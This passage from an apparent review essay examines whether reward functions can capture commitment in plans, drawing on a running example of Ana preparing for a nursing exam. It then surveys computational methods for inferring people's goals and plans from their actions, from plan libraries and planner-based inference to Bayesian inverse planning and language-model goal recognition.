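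The definition covers the intention with which someone acts, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from intentions for the future. They argue that it still captures commitment, because the agent chooses a whole policy, including what it will do later. But the definition assumes that the agent maximises utility, which the people in the restaurant game did not obviously do. A player who went back to the left restaurant took two more steps than necessary. Going right was already the better option even with no outcome guaranteed, so this comparison can't identify anything she intended by going left. The test is good at separating aims from side effects, but it does little to explain why someone sticks to a plan.

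*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) also assesses an agent's intentions from the outside. It uses numerical measures of agency and intention for agents in MDPs to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm.

### From designing agents to describing people

Most of this work was meant for building machines. IRMA, Rao and Georgeff's strategies and the intention databases are designs for artificial agents, and researchers used Tileworld to compare such designs. Cohen and Levesque meant their work to approximate human action as well. Ward and colleagues wanted to assess AI systems that others had already trained.

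A designer can avoid some of the philosophical disputes. Cariani argues that it matters little for AI whether intentions are ultimately made of beliefs and desires, as long as they have a distinct role in the system. The designer also chooses how bold the agent will be, but anyone describing Ana has to find out how bold she is, and her behaviour may not show it. If she stays in on Thursday, she may have dismissed the concert immediately or spent an hour struggling to decide.

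People also break rules that a designer could enforce. Suppose Ana gets discouraged in May and gives up on becoming a nurse, though she hasn't qualified and still thinks she could. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, she never had a persistent goal of becoming a nurse, because the third condition was false all along. Her friends would say that she intended to become one and then gave up. Cohen and Levesque's logic also makes agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, whereas Ana might spend weeks intending to pay both the exam fee and her rent before she notices that she can't afford both.

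Designers can justify a rule for reconsidering intentions purely by its results over many cases. Bratman conjectures that this may suit the architecture of an artificial planner, but he defends a more restricted approach for reflective people. Ana, for example, can think about the rule itself and may see that following it tonight would do her no good.

Cariani leaves open whether a trigger that takes little computation also applies to people. Temptation is one reason to doubt that it does. A Tileworld agent loses only a little time if a high score makes it reconsider, but Ana planned in March partly to avoid choosing in the hour before a concert. If enjoyment is one of the factors that trigger her to reconsider, she will do so on the evenings that tempt her most.

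## Can a reward function express everything a plan expresses?

An MDP agent behaved like the players in the restaurant game only after its designers gave it a record of where it was heading. This suggests that a reward function can do the work of a plan if the agent has the right record. Whether that is true depends on what we ask of the reward function:

1. Is there some function that Ana's behaviour maximises?
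2. Is there a Markovian reward that it maximises, so that the reward for each act depends only on the act and the current state?
3. Does the function preserve the structure of her plan, including what she does for the sake of what?

### Some function always fits

Suppose Ana studies on the first two Thursdays of a month, goes to a concert on the third and studies on the fourth. If we give that history a utility of 1 and every other history 0, she has maximised her utility. But if she had gone to four concerts, we could have given the 1 to that history instead. Because we can construct such a function for anything she does, it can't explain why she did it or predict what she will do next Thursday.

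Rewards can be just as uninformative. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any policy that prescribes one fixed act for each state is optimal under some Markovian reward, such as one that gives 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. They therefore set a harder test, requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly from best to worst. A learning program rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, they argue, so the reward has to guide it among imperfect ones. If a scheduling program can't keep ten Thursdays free for Ana, its reward should at least favour keeping nine over keeping two.

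Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that this is trivially true for anyone with a utility function over histories, if rewards can depend on the whole past. At each step, the reward is the amount by which that step changes the utility:

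r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, and h·t is the same history with step t added. When we add up the rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty one. But to calculate one week's reward, the agent may need to remember everything that has happened so far, which could exceed its memory.

### The same evening after two different pasts

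Suppose an assistant's state records the date, how much anatomy Ana knows and which bands are in town. In March, Ana could decide to study on Tuesdays or on Thursdays. Either way, she could reach the same Thursday in May knowing the same amount of anatomy, with the same concert that night. She should study that night if she chose Thursdays, but is free to go out if she chose Tuesdays. A Markovian reward can't distinguish the two cases, because the state is the same in both.

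A short proof shows that better numbers alone would not solve this problem. Suppose Ana plans to spend Tuesday or Thursday evening studying and the other evening with her mother, and doesn't mind which comes first. The state records only the day. Let S₁ and M₁ be the rewards for studying and for seeing her mother on Tuesday, and S₂ and M₂ the rewards for the same activities on Thursday, after any discount.

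| Tuesday | Thursday | Total reward | Fits her plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Mother | S₁ + M₂ | Yes |
| Mother | Study | M₁ + S₂ | Yes |
| Study | Study | S₁ + S₂ | No |
| Mother | Mother | M₁ + M₂ | No |

The first two totals add to S₁ + S₂ + M₁ + M₂, and so do the last two. If both of the weeks that fit her plan are optimal, each with a total of T, the other two weeks must also add to 2T. Neither can be worth more than T, so each is worth T and is optimal too. Even if one of the good weeks is slightly better than the other, they can't both beat both of the bad ones. For example, if studying earns 3 on Tuesday and 2 on Thursday, and seeing her mother earns 1 and 0, both good weeks are worth 3, but studying twice is worth 5.

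The proof follows an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), in which an agent has to take a different action in each of two states. The paper describes a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. The paper proves that each of these three types includes tasks that no Markovian reward can convey.

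Another of the paper's examples is even closer to commitment. Bob moves around a grid and may choose any of four directions, as long as he sticks to it. No Markovian reward makes those four policies better than all others. Most players in the restaurant game behaved similarly to Bob.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. A suitable reward was less likely to exist when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets can't show how often a real person's plans would cause this problem, but the result shows that it isn't confined to a few contrived examples.

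Bowling and colleagues identify the assumption that these tasks violate. They prove that a Markovian reward can represent someone's preferences over histories exactly when those preferences obey five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility. The fifth concerns time, and together with the others it implies:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

This time t is the first step and h is everything that follows it. The discount γ(t) can vary from step to step, but it always lies between 0 and 1. A first step can therefore reduce the difference in value between two continuations, but it can't reverse their order. Ana's plan requires a reversal, because on Thursday she should see her mother if she studied on Tuesday, and study if she saw her mother on Tuesday. Commitments often cause such reversals, because they change which later acts are right.

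### Writing the commitment into the state

Nothing about Ana's plan for the week is irrational, so a defender of rewards can fairly blame the description of the state. If Thursday's state includes what she did on Tuesday, the reward can be 1 for doing the other thing on Thursday and 0 for everything else. Then only the two good weeks are optimal. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others later solved their own two-state example with a similar addition to the state.

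*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a systematic way to make such additions. A reward machine has a finite number of states of its own, moves between them when certain events occur, and can give different rewards in each. In the simplest example, a robot has to deliver coffee to an office. It earns a reward for reaching the office only after it has picked up the coffee, which moves the machine into a second state. The reward is Markovian if we count the environment's state and the machine's state together, so the robot can still learn by ordinary reinforcement learning.

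A reward machine for Ana's plan could have four states. An evening out earns 0.5 in all of them, and studying earns the following:

| Machine state | Studying on Tuesday | Studying on Thursday | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0 | 0 | Ana settles on Tuesdays or Thursdays |
| Tuesdays | 1 | 0 | The exam takes place, or the college cancels it |
| Thursdays | 0 | 1 | The exam takes place, or the college cancels it |
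| Finished | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

On the night of the concert in May, an agent in the "Thursdays" state earns 1 for studying and 0.5 for going out, so it studies. In the "Tuesdays" state, it goes to the concert. An undecided agent can earn only 1 a week, by going out on both evenings, while a settled agent can earn 1.5. The agent therefore settles on an evening immediately and is indifferent between the two. The machine thus captures much of Bratman's account of intention, including that the agent drops its commitment if the college cancels the exam.

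Because a reward machine has a finite number of states, it can't count without limit. This hardly matters for Ana, since requiring ten Thursdays of study would take only eleven states. Detecting the events that change the machine's state is harder. A robot can tell when it has reached the coffee, but Ana may decide to study on Thursdays while she is doing the washing-up, and an assistant would have to infer her decision from signs such as a dropped shift.

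The machine also doesn't record why she studies. It rewards study for its own sake, so the agent can earn 1.5 a week before the exam but only 1 a week afterwards, and it would keep postponing the exam if it could. A designer could reward only passing, but then the agent would have no reason to keep to Thursdays when another evening would do just as well. Someone who understood Ana's plan could probably find reward values that avoided both problems. But they would be using their knowledge that she studies in order to pass, which is part of her plan and isn't stated in the machine.

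Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend both reward machines and temporal logic for preferences that extend over time. Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Ana's commitment to Thursdays could be written as:

(thursday → study) U exam

The arrow means "if … then" and U means "until". The formula is true if Ana studies every Thursday until the exam and the exam takes place. It is much shorter than the table, and Ana could easily check whether it matches what she meant.

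However, a formula can only be true or false of a given history. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) points out that a formula therefore can't strictly rank even three policies when nothing depends on chance. If Ana misses one Thursday, her formula is false whether or not she misses the others. The planning theory allows people to lapse and still have the same intention, but this formula gives Ana no reason to go back to studying.

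Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective and argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise. Reward machines can express everything that Markovian rewards can. But reward machines, temporal logic and three other methods can each express something that the other four can't. The only method that can express every objective is to list all the policies in order of preference. Such a list, like a utility function that fits any history, doesn't explain why one policy is better than another.

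### Goals that need more than memory

Adding a better record of the past to the state also lets a reward function express some attitudes to risk. Suppose Ana prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A utility equal to the square root of her total reward would explain this, since √5 is about 2.2 and half of √11 is about 1.7. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward can reproduce this kind of utility in general, at least if the discount factor is 0.5 or more. Whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much the agent has already gained, so the state needs to include a running total.

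Other goals can't be expressed as a sum of rewards even with a perfect memory. Ana might have a personal policy of putting patients first and considering pay only to break ties. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can combine several objectives only by giving each a weight and adding them up. If patients have 1,000 times the weight of pay, a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping a patient by one unit is worth only 0.1 units of pay, so Ana would give it up for one unit of pay, which her policy forbids. A large weight might still match her choices in most real cases, because she rarely faces such tiny probabilities.

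They prove the same for thresholds, such as maximising free time once some other objective has reached an acceptable level. Suppose Ana wants at least an 80% chance of passing but doesn't care about improving on that. If her utility for passing is higher than for failing, then a 90% chance has a higher expected utility than an 80% chance. Subramani and colleagues use a similar example, with a threshold of 50%, to show that even a utility function over whole histories can't express every ranking of policies. Some function fits whatever Ana actually does, but it may not rank the alternatives as she would.

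Subramani and colleagues leave open whether goals that break the axioms of expected utility are reasonable. Someone with many plans may have good reason to stop working on one once it is likely enough to succeed, though she might welcome a higher chance of success if she had to give up nothing for it.

One remedy is to keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that some set of rewards can pick out any collection of policies that don't involve chance. In Ana's week, each evening of study could earn a point of one kind and each evening with her mother a point of another, and a good week would need at least one point of each kind. Both good weeks score (1, 1). The bad weeks score (2, 0) and (0, 2), so they fail without any need for a record of what Ana did on Tuesday.

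Skalse and Abate also discuss goals about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to where it started. Until she chooses a branch, Ana might similarly want to avoid anything that would prevent her from becoming a mental health nurse. A designer who knows the college's rules can penalise each act that would close off this option. But apart from trivial cases, no single reward expresses such a goal in every environment. If the college changed its entry requirements, the designer would have to write a new reward, even though Ana's plan to keep the option open would stay the same.

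### Translating between intentions and policies

*On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) shows how to translate each into the other. The paper treats an intention as a state the agent is committed to reaching, and a plan as a sequence of actions for getting there.

One method of converting between plans and policies turns a plan into a policy by giving its steps increasing values. If Ana's plan is to borrow a book, register, study and sit the exam, and the plan has a utility of 1, the steps are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. A standard algorithm for solving MDPs then spreads these values to nearby states, so the policy can lead Ana back to the plan by another route if, for example, the library has lent out the book. To extract a plan from a policy, the method follows the policy from the current state, assuming that each action has its most likely result,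 until it reaches a state of locally highest value, which it treats as the intention.

Simari and Parsons call a policy derived from the agent's current plans a "snapshot", because it may become invalid if the agent changes its mind. One solution is to work out which intention the agent would adopt in each possible state, though this takes at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly. It also assumes that the state determines the intention. On that Thursday in May, the state doesn't determine whether Ana settled on Tuesdays or Thursdays, so the state would already have to include her commitment.

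The translation is still useful when an optimal policy is too hard to compute. In their later book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, Simari and Parsons report that MDP agents consistently outperformed BDI agents in small Tileworlds, but not in worlds too large to solve exactly. This supports Bratman's argument that plans are valuable because agents have limited time to think.

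### What a plan leaves out

To combine several plans into one policy, Simari and Parsons need a utility for each plan and an order for processing them. Neither comes from the structure of the plans. Ana's plan to take the exam and her plan to repaint the kitchen both have a goal, some means and some gaps. Nothing in that structure shows that she would put off painting to study but not studying to paint.

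Plans also don't determine how much to spend on reducing a risk. Suppose a £300 revision course would raise Ana's chance of passing from 70% to 80%. The course is a possible means of carrying out her plan to pass, but the plan doesn't determine whether it is worth the money. If passing is worth £5,000 to her, the extra 10 percentage points are worth £500 and she should take the course, but if passing is worth £2,000, they are worth only £200 and she shouldn't.

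One way to avoid putting a value on the goal is to assume that people try to make success as likely as possible. Cano Córdoba defines intention in an MDP this way, as maximising the probability of reaching a certain set of states. That definition may suit assessing a machine with a single task, but it is too demanding for Ana. If she intended to pass, she would have to pay for every course that helped at all and never go to a concert.

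If her mother's operation falls on the day of the exam, the consistency norm requires Ana to give up one of her plans but doesn't determine which. Bratman doesn't claim otherwise, and IRMA compares options in a separate stage. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991), Rao and Georgeff use decision theory to choose between plans. They translate a decision tree with probabilities and payoffs into the possible worlds of their BDI logic, then use a decision rule to select the best plans, which become the agent's intentions.

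But decision theory can't always supply a ranking either. The completeness axiom requires that, for any two options, Ana either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must exclude goals involving incomparable or incommensurable values. Ana's choice between midwifery and mental health nursing, which an extra £200 didn't settle, seems to involve such values.

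Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing incomplete preferences with utilities that have several components. For example, midwifery might score (8, 5) and mental health nursing (5, 8). One option is better than another only if it scores at least as high on both components and higher on one. Adding £200 to midwifery could raise its score to (8.1, 5). Midwifery with the money is then better than midwifery without it, but still neither better nor worse than mental health nursing.

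This leaves Ana open to a different mistake. She could give up a midwifery place that comes with the £200 for a place in mental health nursing, and later exchange that for a midwifery place without the money. Neither exchange goes against her preferences, but she ends up £200 worse off. If she had settled on mental health nursing after the first exchange, she would have refused the second. She could also avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up. But to follow that rule she has to remember her earlier choices, as she does when she keeps to a plan.

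## How can a computer work out someone's plan from their actions?

To keep a record of what Ana has settled on, an assistant may have to infer it from her actions. She may never mention the exam, and the assistant may see only that she has given up her Thursday shift and borrowed an anatomy book. Goal recognition means inferring from such actions what someone is trying to achieve, and plan recognition means also inferring how they are going about it.

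### Matching actions to a library of plans

Early programs relied on a plan library written in advance, like the one in IRMA. Henry Kautz and James Allen gave the task its classic form in 1986. Their method looks for the fewest top-level plans that would account for all the observed actions, where a top-level plan is one that isn't a step in a larger plan.

Suppose the library contains three plans. Preparing for a nursing exam includes giving up a shift and borrowing an anatomy book. Learning to draw people includes borrowing the book, and caring for a parent includes giving up a shift. Either the exam plan or the other two plans together could explain Ana's actions. The method infers that she is preparing for the exam because that explanation needs only one plan.

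If the observer had seen only the book, the exam and the drawing would explain it equally well. The method would then conclude that Ana is doing one or the other, and that anything true in both cases is true, such as that she will need somewhere quiet to work. In a later chapter, Kautz stresses that such conclusions follow by ordinary deduction from the observations, the library and some explicit assumptions, including that the library is complete. Earlier programs had reversed the library's rules, so that if a plan included an action, the action "may" imply the plan, and this produced very large numbers of possible plans.

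The smallest explanation isn't always the most probable. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people like Ana are preparing for a nursing exam, 1 in 20 are learning to draw and 1 in 10 are caring for a parent. If drawing and caring are independent, 1 in 200 are doing both. That explanation is therefore five times as likely as the exam before we consider how well each predicts what she did.

*A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) describes a program that chooses the most probable plans instead of the fewest. The program builds a Bayesian network, a diagram of statements in which arrows run from causes to effects and each statement has a probability that depends on its causes. Their *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* shows how the network grows as the program reads a story. After reading "Jack went to the liquor-store", the program adds a possible plan to buy liquor.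 It adds the plan's other steps only if the plan isn't too improbable, which keeps the network small.

The program also has to judge whether an object is related to a plan. Charniak and Goldman (1989), in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, point out that people judge this differently in stories than in real life. If a story mentions that Ana wants a new career and has an anatomy book on her shelf, readers will connect the two. A visitor who noticed the book might not, because people own many things that play no part in their plans.

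Charniak and Goldman trace this difference to the network's prior probability that the object observed is the one the plan uses. Seeing the book roughly doubles the probability of a plan that requires an anatomy book if this prior equals the share of all objects that are anatomy books, but changes it very little if the prior is far lower. The prior should be higher in stories because authors select what to mention. If an author is 100 times as likely to mention an object with a role in a plan as an arbitrary object, a mention makes such a role 100 times as probable. By the same reasoning, an assistant should learn more from Ana mentioning the book than from finding it in her library record.

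The weakness of this approach is that people have to supply so much information, including the plans in the library and the probabilities. Charniak and Goldman wanted to base their probabilities on statistics but didn't know how to collect the data. And if Ana prepares for the exam in a way that nobody wrote down, no plan in the library will match her actions.

### Running a planner for each possible goal

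A planner, or planning program, can find a way to reach a goal without a library, using only a description of what each action requires and what it changes. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with planners. Their method accepts a goal as an explanation if at least one optimal plan for reaching it contains the observed actions in the order they were observed.

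The 2009 method works only if people never waste effort. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* gave the example of someone who takes an indirect route across a grid to one of six possible destinations. The route doesn't match any of the most efficient plans for reaching any destination, so the method rules out all six, including the one the person reaches.

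Their new version compares two costs for each goal G. One is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and the other is the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. Applying Boltzmann choice to these costs gives the probability of the observations if the person has that goal:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · [c(G, O) − c(G, not O)]))

Suppose the observed action is that Ana gives up her Thursday shift, and the observer is considering two goals. Without the shift, passing the exam costs her 6 units of effort. If she keeps the shift, it costs 8, because she has to study late at night. Saving for a car costs 9 without the shift, because she has to find other work, and 7 with it. With β = 1, the results are:

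| Goal | Cost if she gives up the shift | Cost if she keeps it | Difference | P(O given G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the exam | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 |
| Save for a car | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0.12 |

If the observer thought the two goals equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule makes the exam 88% probable. If the observer had thought there was a 90% chance that she was saving for a car, the probability of the exam would rise from 10% to 45%.

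Asking only how much the observed actions lengthen the route to each goal would miss some evidence. Ramírez and Geffner imagine a walker on a grid who can't move diagonally and whose first step is straight up. The three possible destinations are all further up, one to the left, one directly above and one to the right. The step doesn't lengthen the shortest route to any of them. But someone going left or right could have started sideways without walking any further, while someone going to the middle would have had to take two extra steps to avoid this one. With β = 1 and equal priors, the formula gives the middle destination a probability of 47% and the others 27% each.

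The formula compares only the best plan that includes the observed action with the best plan that doesn't. If four plans for a goal are equally good and only one includes the observed action, the formula gives that action a probability of one half, though we might expect to see it a quarter of the time. Ramírez and Geffner accept this as an approximation.

The method is also slow, because the planner has to run twice for each goal. In one test, a program had to work out which of 20 words someone was spelling with lettered blocks. This took between 20 and 35 minutes per problem on average with a planner that always found the best possible plan, and less than a minute with one that stopped at the first plan it found. But even given every action, the program using the faster planner had the correct word among its top choices only 73% of the time, compared with 100% for the slower one.

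The same calculation can help a machine make its own goals obvious. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) compares the costs of two optimal plans to estimate what an observer would infer, then uses that estimate to make an agent's plans easier to read. The method can also account for observers who miss some of the agent's actions.

### Counting steps that nobody can avoid

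Some steps are part of every plan for a goal. Ana can study from any book on any evening, but she can't take the exam without registering. Planning researchers call such a step a landmark. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses landmarks to avoid running a planner repeatedly.

Their program finds landmarks by working backwards from the goal. If every action that achieves one landmark requires the same condition, that condition is a candidate. To check it, the program removes every action that could produce the condition, then tests whether the goal can still be reached in a simplified world where actions never undo anything. If the goal can't be reached, the candidate is a landmark. Finding all the landmarks can be as hard as planning, so the program looks only for those it can find quickly.

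The computer then calculates what share of each goal's landmarks the person has already reached. In one example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD, and the computer sees them lift E off A and put it on D. This brings the total to 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD, so RED comes first with 60%. A cautious designer could keep every goal within 10 percentage points of the leader, which would retain BED as well.

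The program can also fill in actions that the observer missed. If Ana must register for the exam before she receives a candidate number, and the observer sees the number on her desk, the program counts her as registered.

But the score also counts landmarks that were already true before the person acted, such as three of the six for RED. Similarly, if Ana finished school years ago, she has reached a landmark for every career that requires a school certificate, even those that don't interest her. Pereira and colleagues partly address this problem with a second measure, which gives more weight to landmarks that few of the candidate goals share.

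They also discard a goal when the person destroys something the goal requires and no action can restore it. This saves time, but a person may still be trying to achieve a goal that has become impossible. Suppose Ana tries to confirm her exam registration but cancels it by mistake, after the deadline for registering again. She can no longer take the exam in June, so the program would discard that goal, even though she is at home studying for it.

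### Bayesian inverse planning

Psychologists have studied the same problem to find out how people understand one another. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have been heading erratically for her present destination all along, changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and gone on to the next thing.

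Their method, inverse planning, uses an MDP in which each step carries a small penalty until the person reaches her goal. For each possible goal, the program works out how someone with that goal would probably move, allowing for some random error, and then uses Bayes' rule to find which goal best explains the actual path. Baker and colleagues built a version for each account of the woman in the street. In the first, people have one fixed goal. In the second, the goal can change after any step, and in the third, people can have a subgoal on the way.

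They then compared these models with human judgments. Sixteen people watched 99 animations of "aliens" moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked places. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. The model with changing goals matched their ratings best, and the match was close across the various mazes and paths. It did better than both the model with a fixed goal and a simple rule that the goal is whatever the alien has just moved towards.

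The participants also considered what the alien could have done but didn't. When the alien walked around a wall that had a gap offering a short cut to one of the places, they soon rated that place as a less likely goal. If the wall was solid, they inferred much less from the same path. Ramírez and Geffner make the same comparison with their two costs.

These were tiny mazes with every possible goal marked on the screen. A program that works this way also has to calculate in advance the best action for each goal in every state, which becomes impossible in larger problems. It allows only for random slips in carrying out a good plan, but people also make bad plans.

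### Inferring goals from plans that fail

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who plans a little at a time. The simulated person searches for a way to reach her goal, but stops after considering a limited, randomly chosen number of possibilities. She then carries out a partial plan that leads to the most promising place she has found. She plans again only when she finishes it or ends up somewhere she didn't expect.

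Their program, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, uses this model to infer both the goal and the partial plan:

1. It starts with a set of guesses, each of which pairs a possible goal with a plan that is empty at first.
2. After each observation, it extends any plan that has run out or gone off course, by simulating a short burst of planning from the current state.
3. It gives more weight to guesses that predicted what the person did and less to the others.
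4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the rest. It can also bring back a goal it had dropped if the person seems to be getting close to it.

The program never has to solve the whole problem for each goal, because it plans no further ahead than the person it is simulating.

One of their tests is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one recording, the agent uses its first key to get closer to the blue gem when it should have collected two other keys, so it can never reach that gem. The program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because someone who wanted it but didn't look far enough ahead might make this mistake. It could reason the same way about Ana's cancelled registration, as long as its model allowed for the wrong click.

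In another recording, the agent sets off with one key, then turns back for a second key that it needs for the blue gem. The comparison method, a form of Bayesian IRL that assumes Boltzmann choice, still favoured the yellow gem after the agent turned back. Under that assumption, people make random errors at each step, so turning back is a fairly likely error and isn't strong evidence of a different goal.

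Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at several points in ten recordings, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans. The program's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. This was a pilot study, but the difference is large, and recordings like the one with the second key make the reason clear.

After three-quarters of the actions in the gem maze, the program's top choice was correct in 74% of cases. Standard Bayesian IRL was correct in 33%, no better than guessing, because it couldn't finish its calculations. In a much smaller taxi problem, where it could finish them, it was correct in 92% of cases, compared with 67% for the new program. The new program also had an advantage in many of the tests because the recordings came from the same model of short-sighted planning that it assumes. With recordings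 from five real people, it still identified the right goal in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% in a block-stacking task.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to model how people fail, so that the machines don't treat a failure as evidence that someone never wanted the goal. They also warn that governments and security agencies could use a mature version of the technology to look for "suspicious intent". The researchers' program selects from a short list of final goals, so it can't yet represent that Ana wants to pass the exam in order to become a nurse.

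### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model contains a lot of information about why people borrow anatomy books. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four models in May on standard problems from four planning domains: stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages and operating robots at a dock. They gave each model the rules of the domain, the starting state, the possible goals and some of the actions, but no worked examples. The model had to give each goal a probability and then name the most likely one, or several if they were tied.

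An answer counted as accurate if the correct goal was among those named. Precision gives less credit for ties, so a model that names five goals including the correct one scores 20% on that problem. The table compares the models with the landmark method when they saw about 10% of the actions and when they saw all of them:

| Method | Accuracy, 10% seen | Goals named, 10% seen | Precision, 10% seen | Accuracy, all seen | Precision, all seen |
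|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 1.3 | 39.4% | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 4.9 | 27.6% | 96.9% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 4.6 | 14.9% | 78.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 4.1 | 16.4% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 0.1 | 3.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% |

With few actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, included the correct goal much more often than the landmark method, but it also named more goals per problem, almost five compared with 1.3. There were 14.5 possible goals on average, so random guessing would include the correct one about a third of the time with five guesses and about 9% of the time with 1.3. Compared with guessing the same number of goals at random, GPT-OSS was about twice as accurate and the landmark method about five times as accurate.

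The campus problems are an extreme case. They have only two possible goals, and GPT-4o had an accuracy of 100% with 10% of the actions visible. Its answers included both goals nearly every time, so its precision was 53%. Older methods also benefit from counting an answer as correct whenever it includes the true goal. When Ramírez and Geffner's program was given 10% of the actions in the task with 20 words, its top choices always included the correct word, but there were six of them on average.

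Which score matters depends on what the assistant does next. A list of five possible goals that includes the right one two-thirds of the time may be quite useful if the assistant is going to ask Ana what she is working towards. But it needs to be right about a single goal before it cancels her Thursday appointments without asking.

With every action visible, ties hardly affect the comparison. GPT-OSS was nearly as accurate as the landmark method and had higher precision. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, was no more accurate with all the actions than with a tenth of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge of the domain and didn't combine the evidence. Its explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-OSS usually worked out what the observed actions had changed and counted how many facts in each goal were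 now true. GPT-5.4 often reasoned well about missing actions but sometimes settled on one goal too early.

These results may understate what the models can do. The instructions asked for probabilities first and an explanation afterwards, so the explanation couldn't improve the answer. GPT-OSS wrote about 7,800 tokens per problem when all the actions were visible, while GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,100, and some of the difference in accuracy may come from how much work each model did before it answered. The instructions also didn't mention that actions might be missing, so Qwen sometimes declared an incomplete sequence impossible. Qwen also often returned nothing. Since the weaker models had trouble with using evidence rather than with understanding the domains, later models that reason more carefully could do much better.

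The test also didn't cover language models' clearest advantage, which is that they can work without a list of possible goals or an exact description of every action. Gusmão and colleagues supplied both, as the landmark method requires. Nobody has written such a description of Ana's life. A language model can suggest that someone who drops a shift and borrows an anatomy book may be training as a nurse, even if nobody has listed nursing as a possible goal.

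### Goals, plans and commitment

The methods differ in how much of a plan they recover:

| Method | What it infers | How it represents commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Plan library | The goal and a complete plan | It doesn't |
| Comparing costs | The goal, with one complete plan as a by-product | It doesn't |
| Landmarks | The goal | It doesn't |
| Inverse planning in an MDP | The goal, and in one version a subgoal | A fixed chance that the goal changes after each step |
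| Sequential Inverse Plan Search | The goal and a partial plan | The person follows her plan until it runs out or something unexpected happens |
| Language models, as tested | The goal | It doesn't |

A complete plan may include steps that Ana hasn't decided on. A library entry for taking an exam might include travelling there by bus, and a planner will choose the bus if it is cheapest. An assistant that relied on either might conclude that she intends to take the bus, when she hasn't thought about it yet. Sequential Inverse Plan Search is closer to Bratman's theory because it infers partial plans, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as intentions, citing Bratman.

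Their simulated person also shows some commitment, since she doesn't reconsider at every step. But she commits only to a route, and her goal is fixed from the start. If her goal were just to reach a restaurant, then after the drift in the restaurant game she would plan again and probably go to the nearer one, as the MDP agent did.

In Baker and colleagues' model, goals change too easily. The model best fitted participants' ratings with a 25% chance of a new goal after each step. Taken literally, only about 6% of people would still have their original goal after ten steps. The number more likely reflects how quickly the participants discounted what they had seen earlier. The chance of a new goal also stays the same whatever happens, even if the college cancels the exam.

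## Are plans easier to learn from behaviour than rewards?

Whether a program infers Ana's plan or her reward function from what she did, many explanations fit. The problem is best understood for rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, pointed out that infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with any observed behaviour, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recounts. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every way of spending Thursday equally good, so whatever Ana does is optimal.

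### What behaviour reveals about rewards

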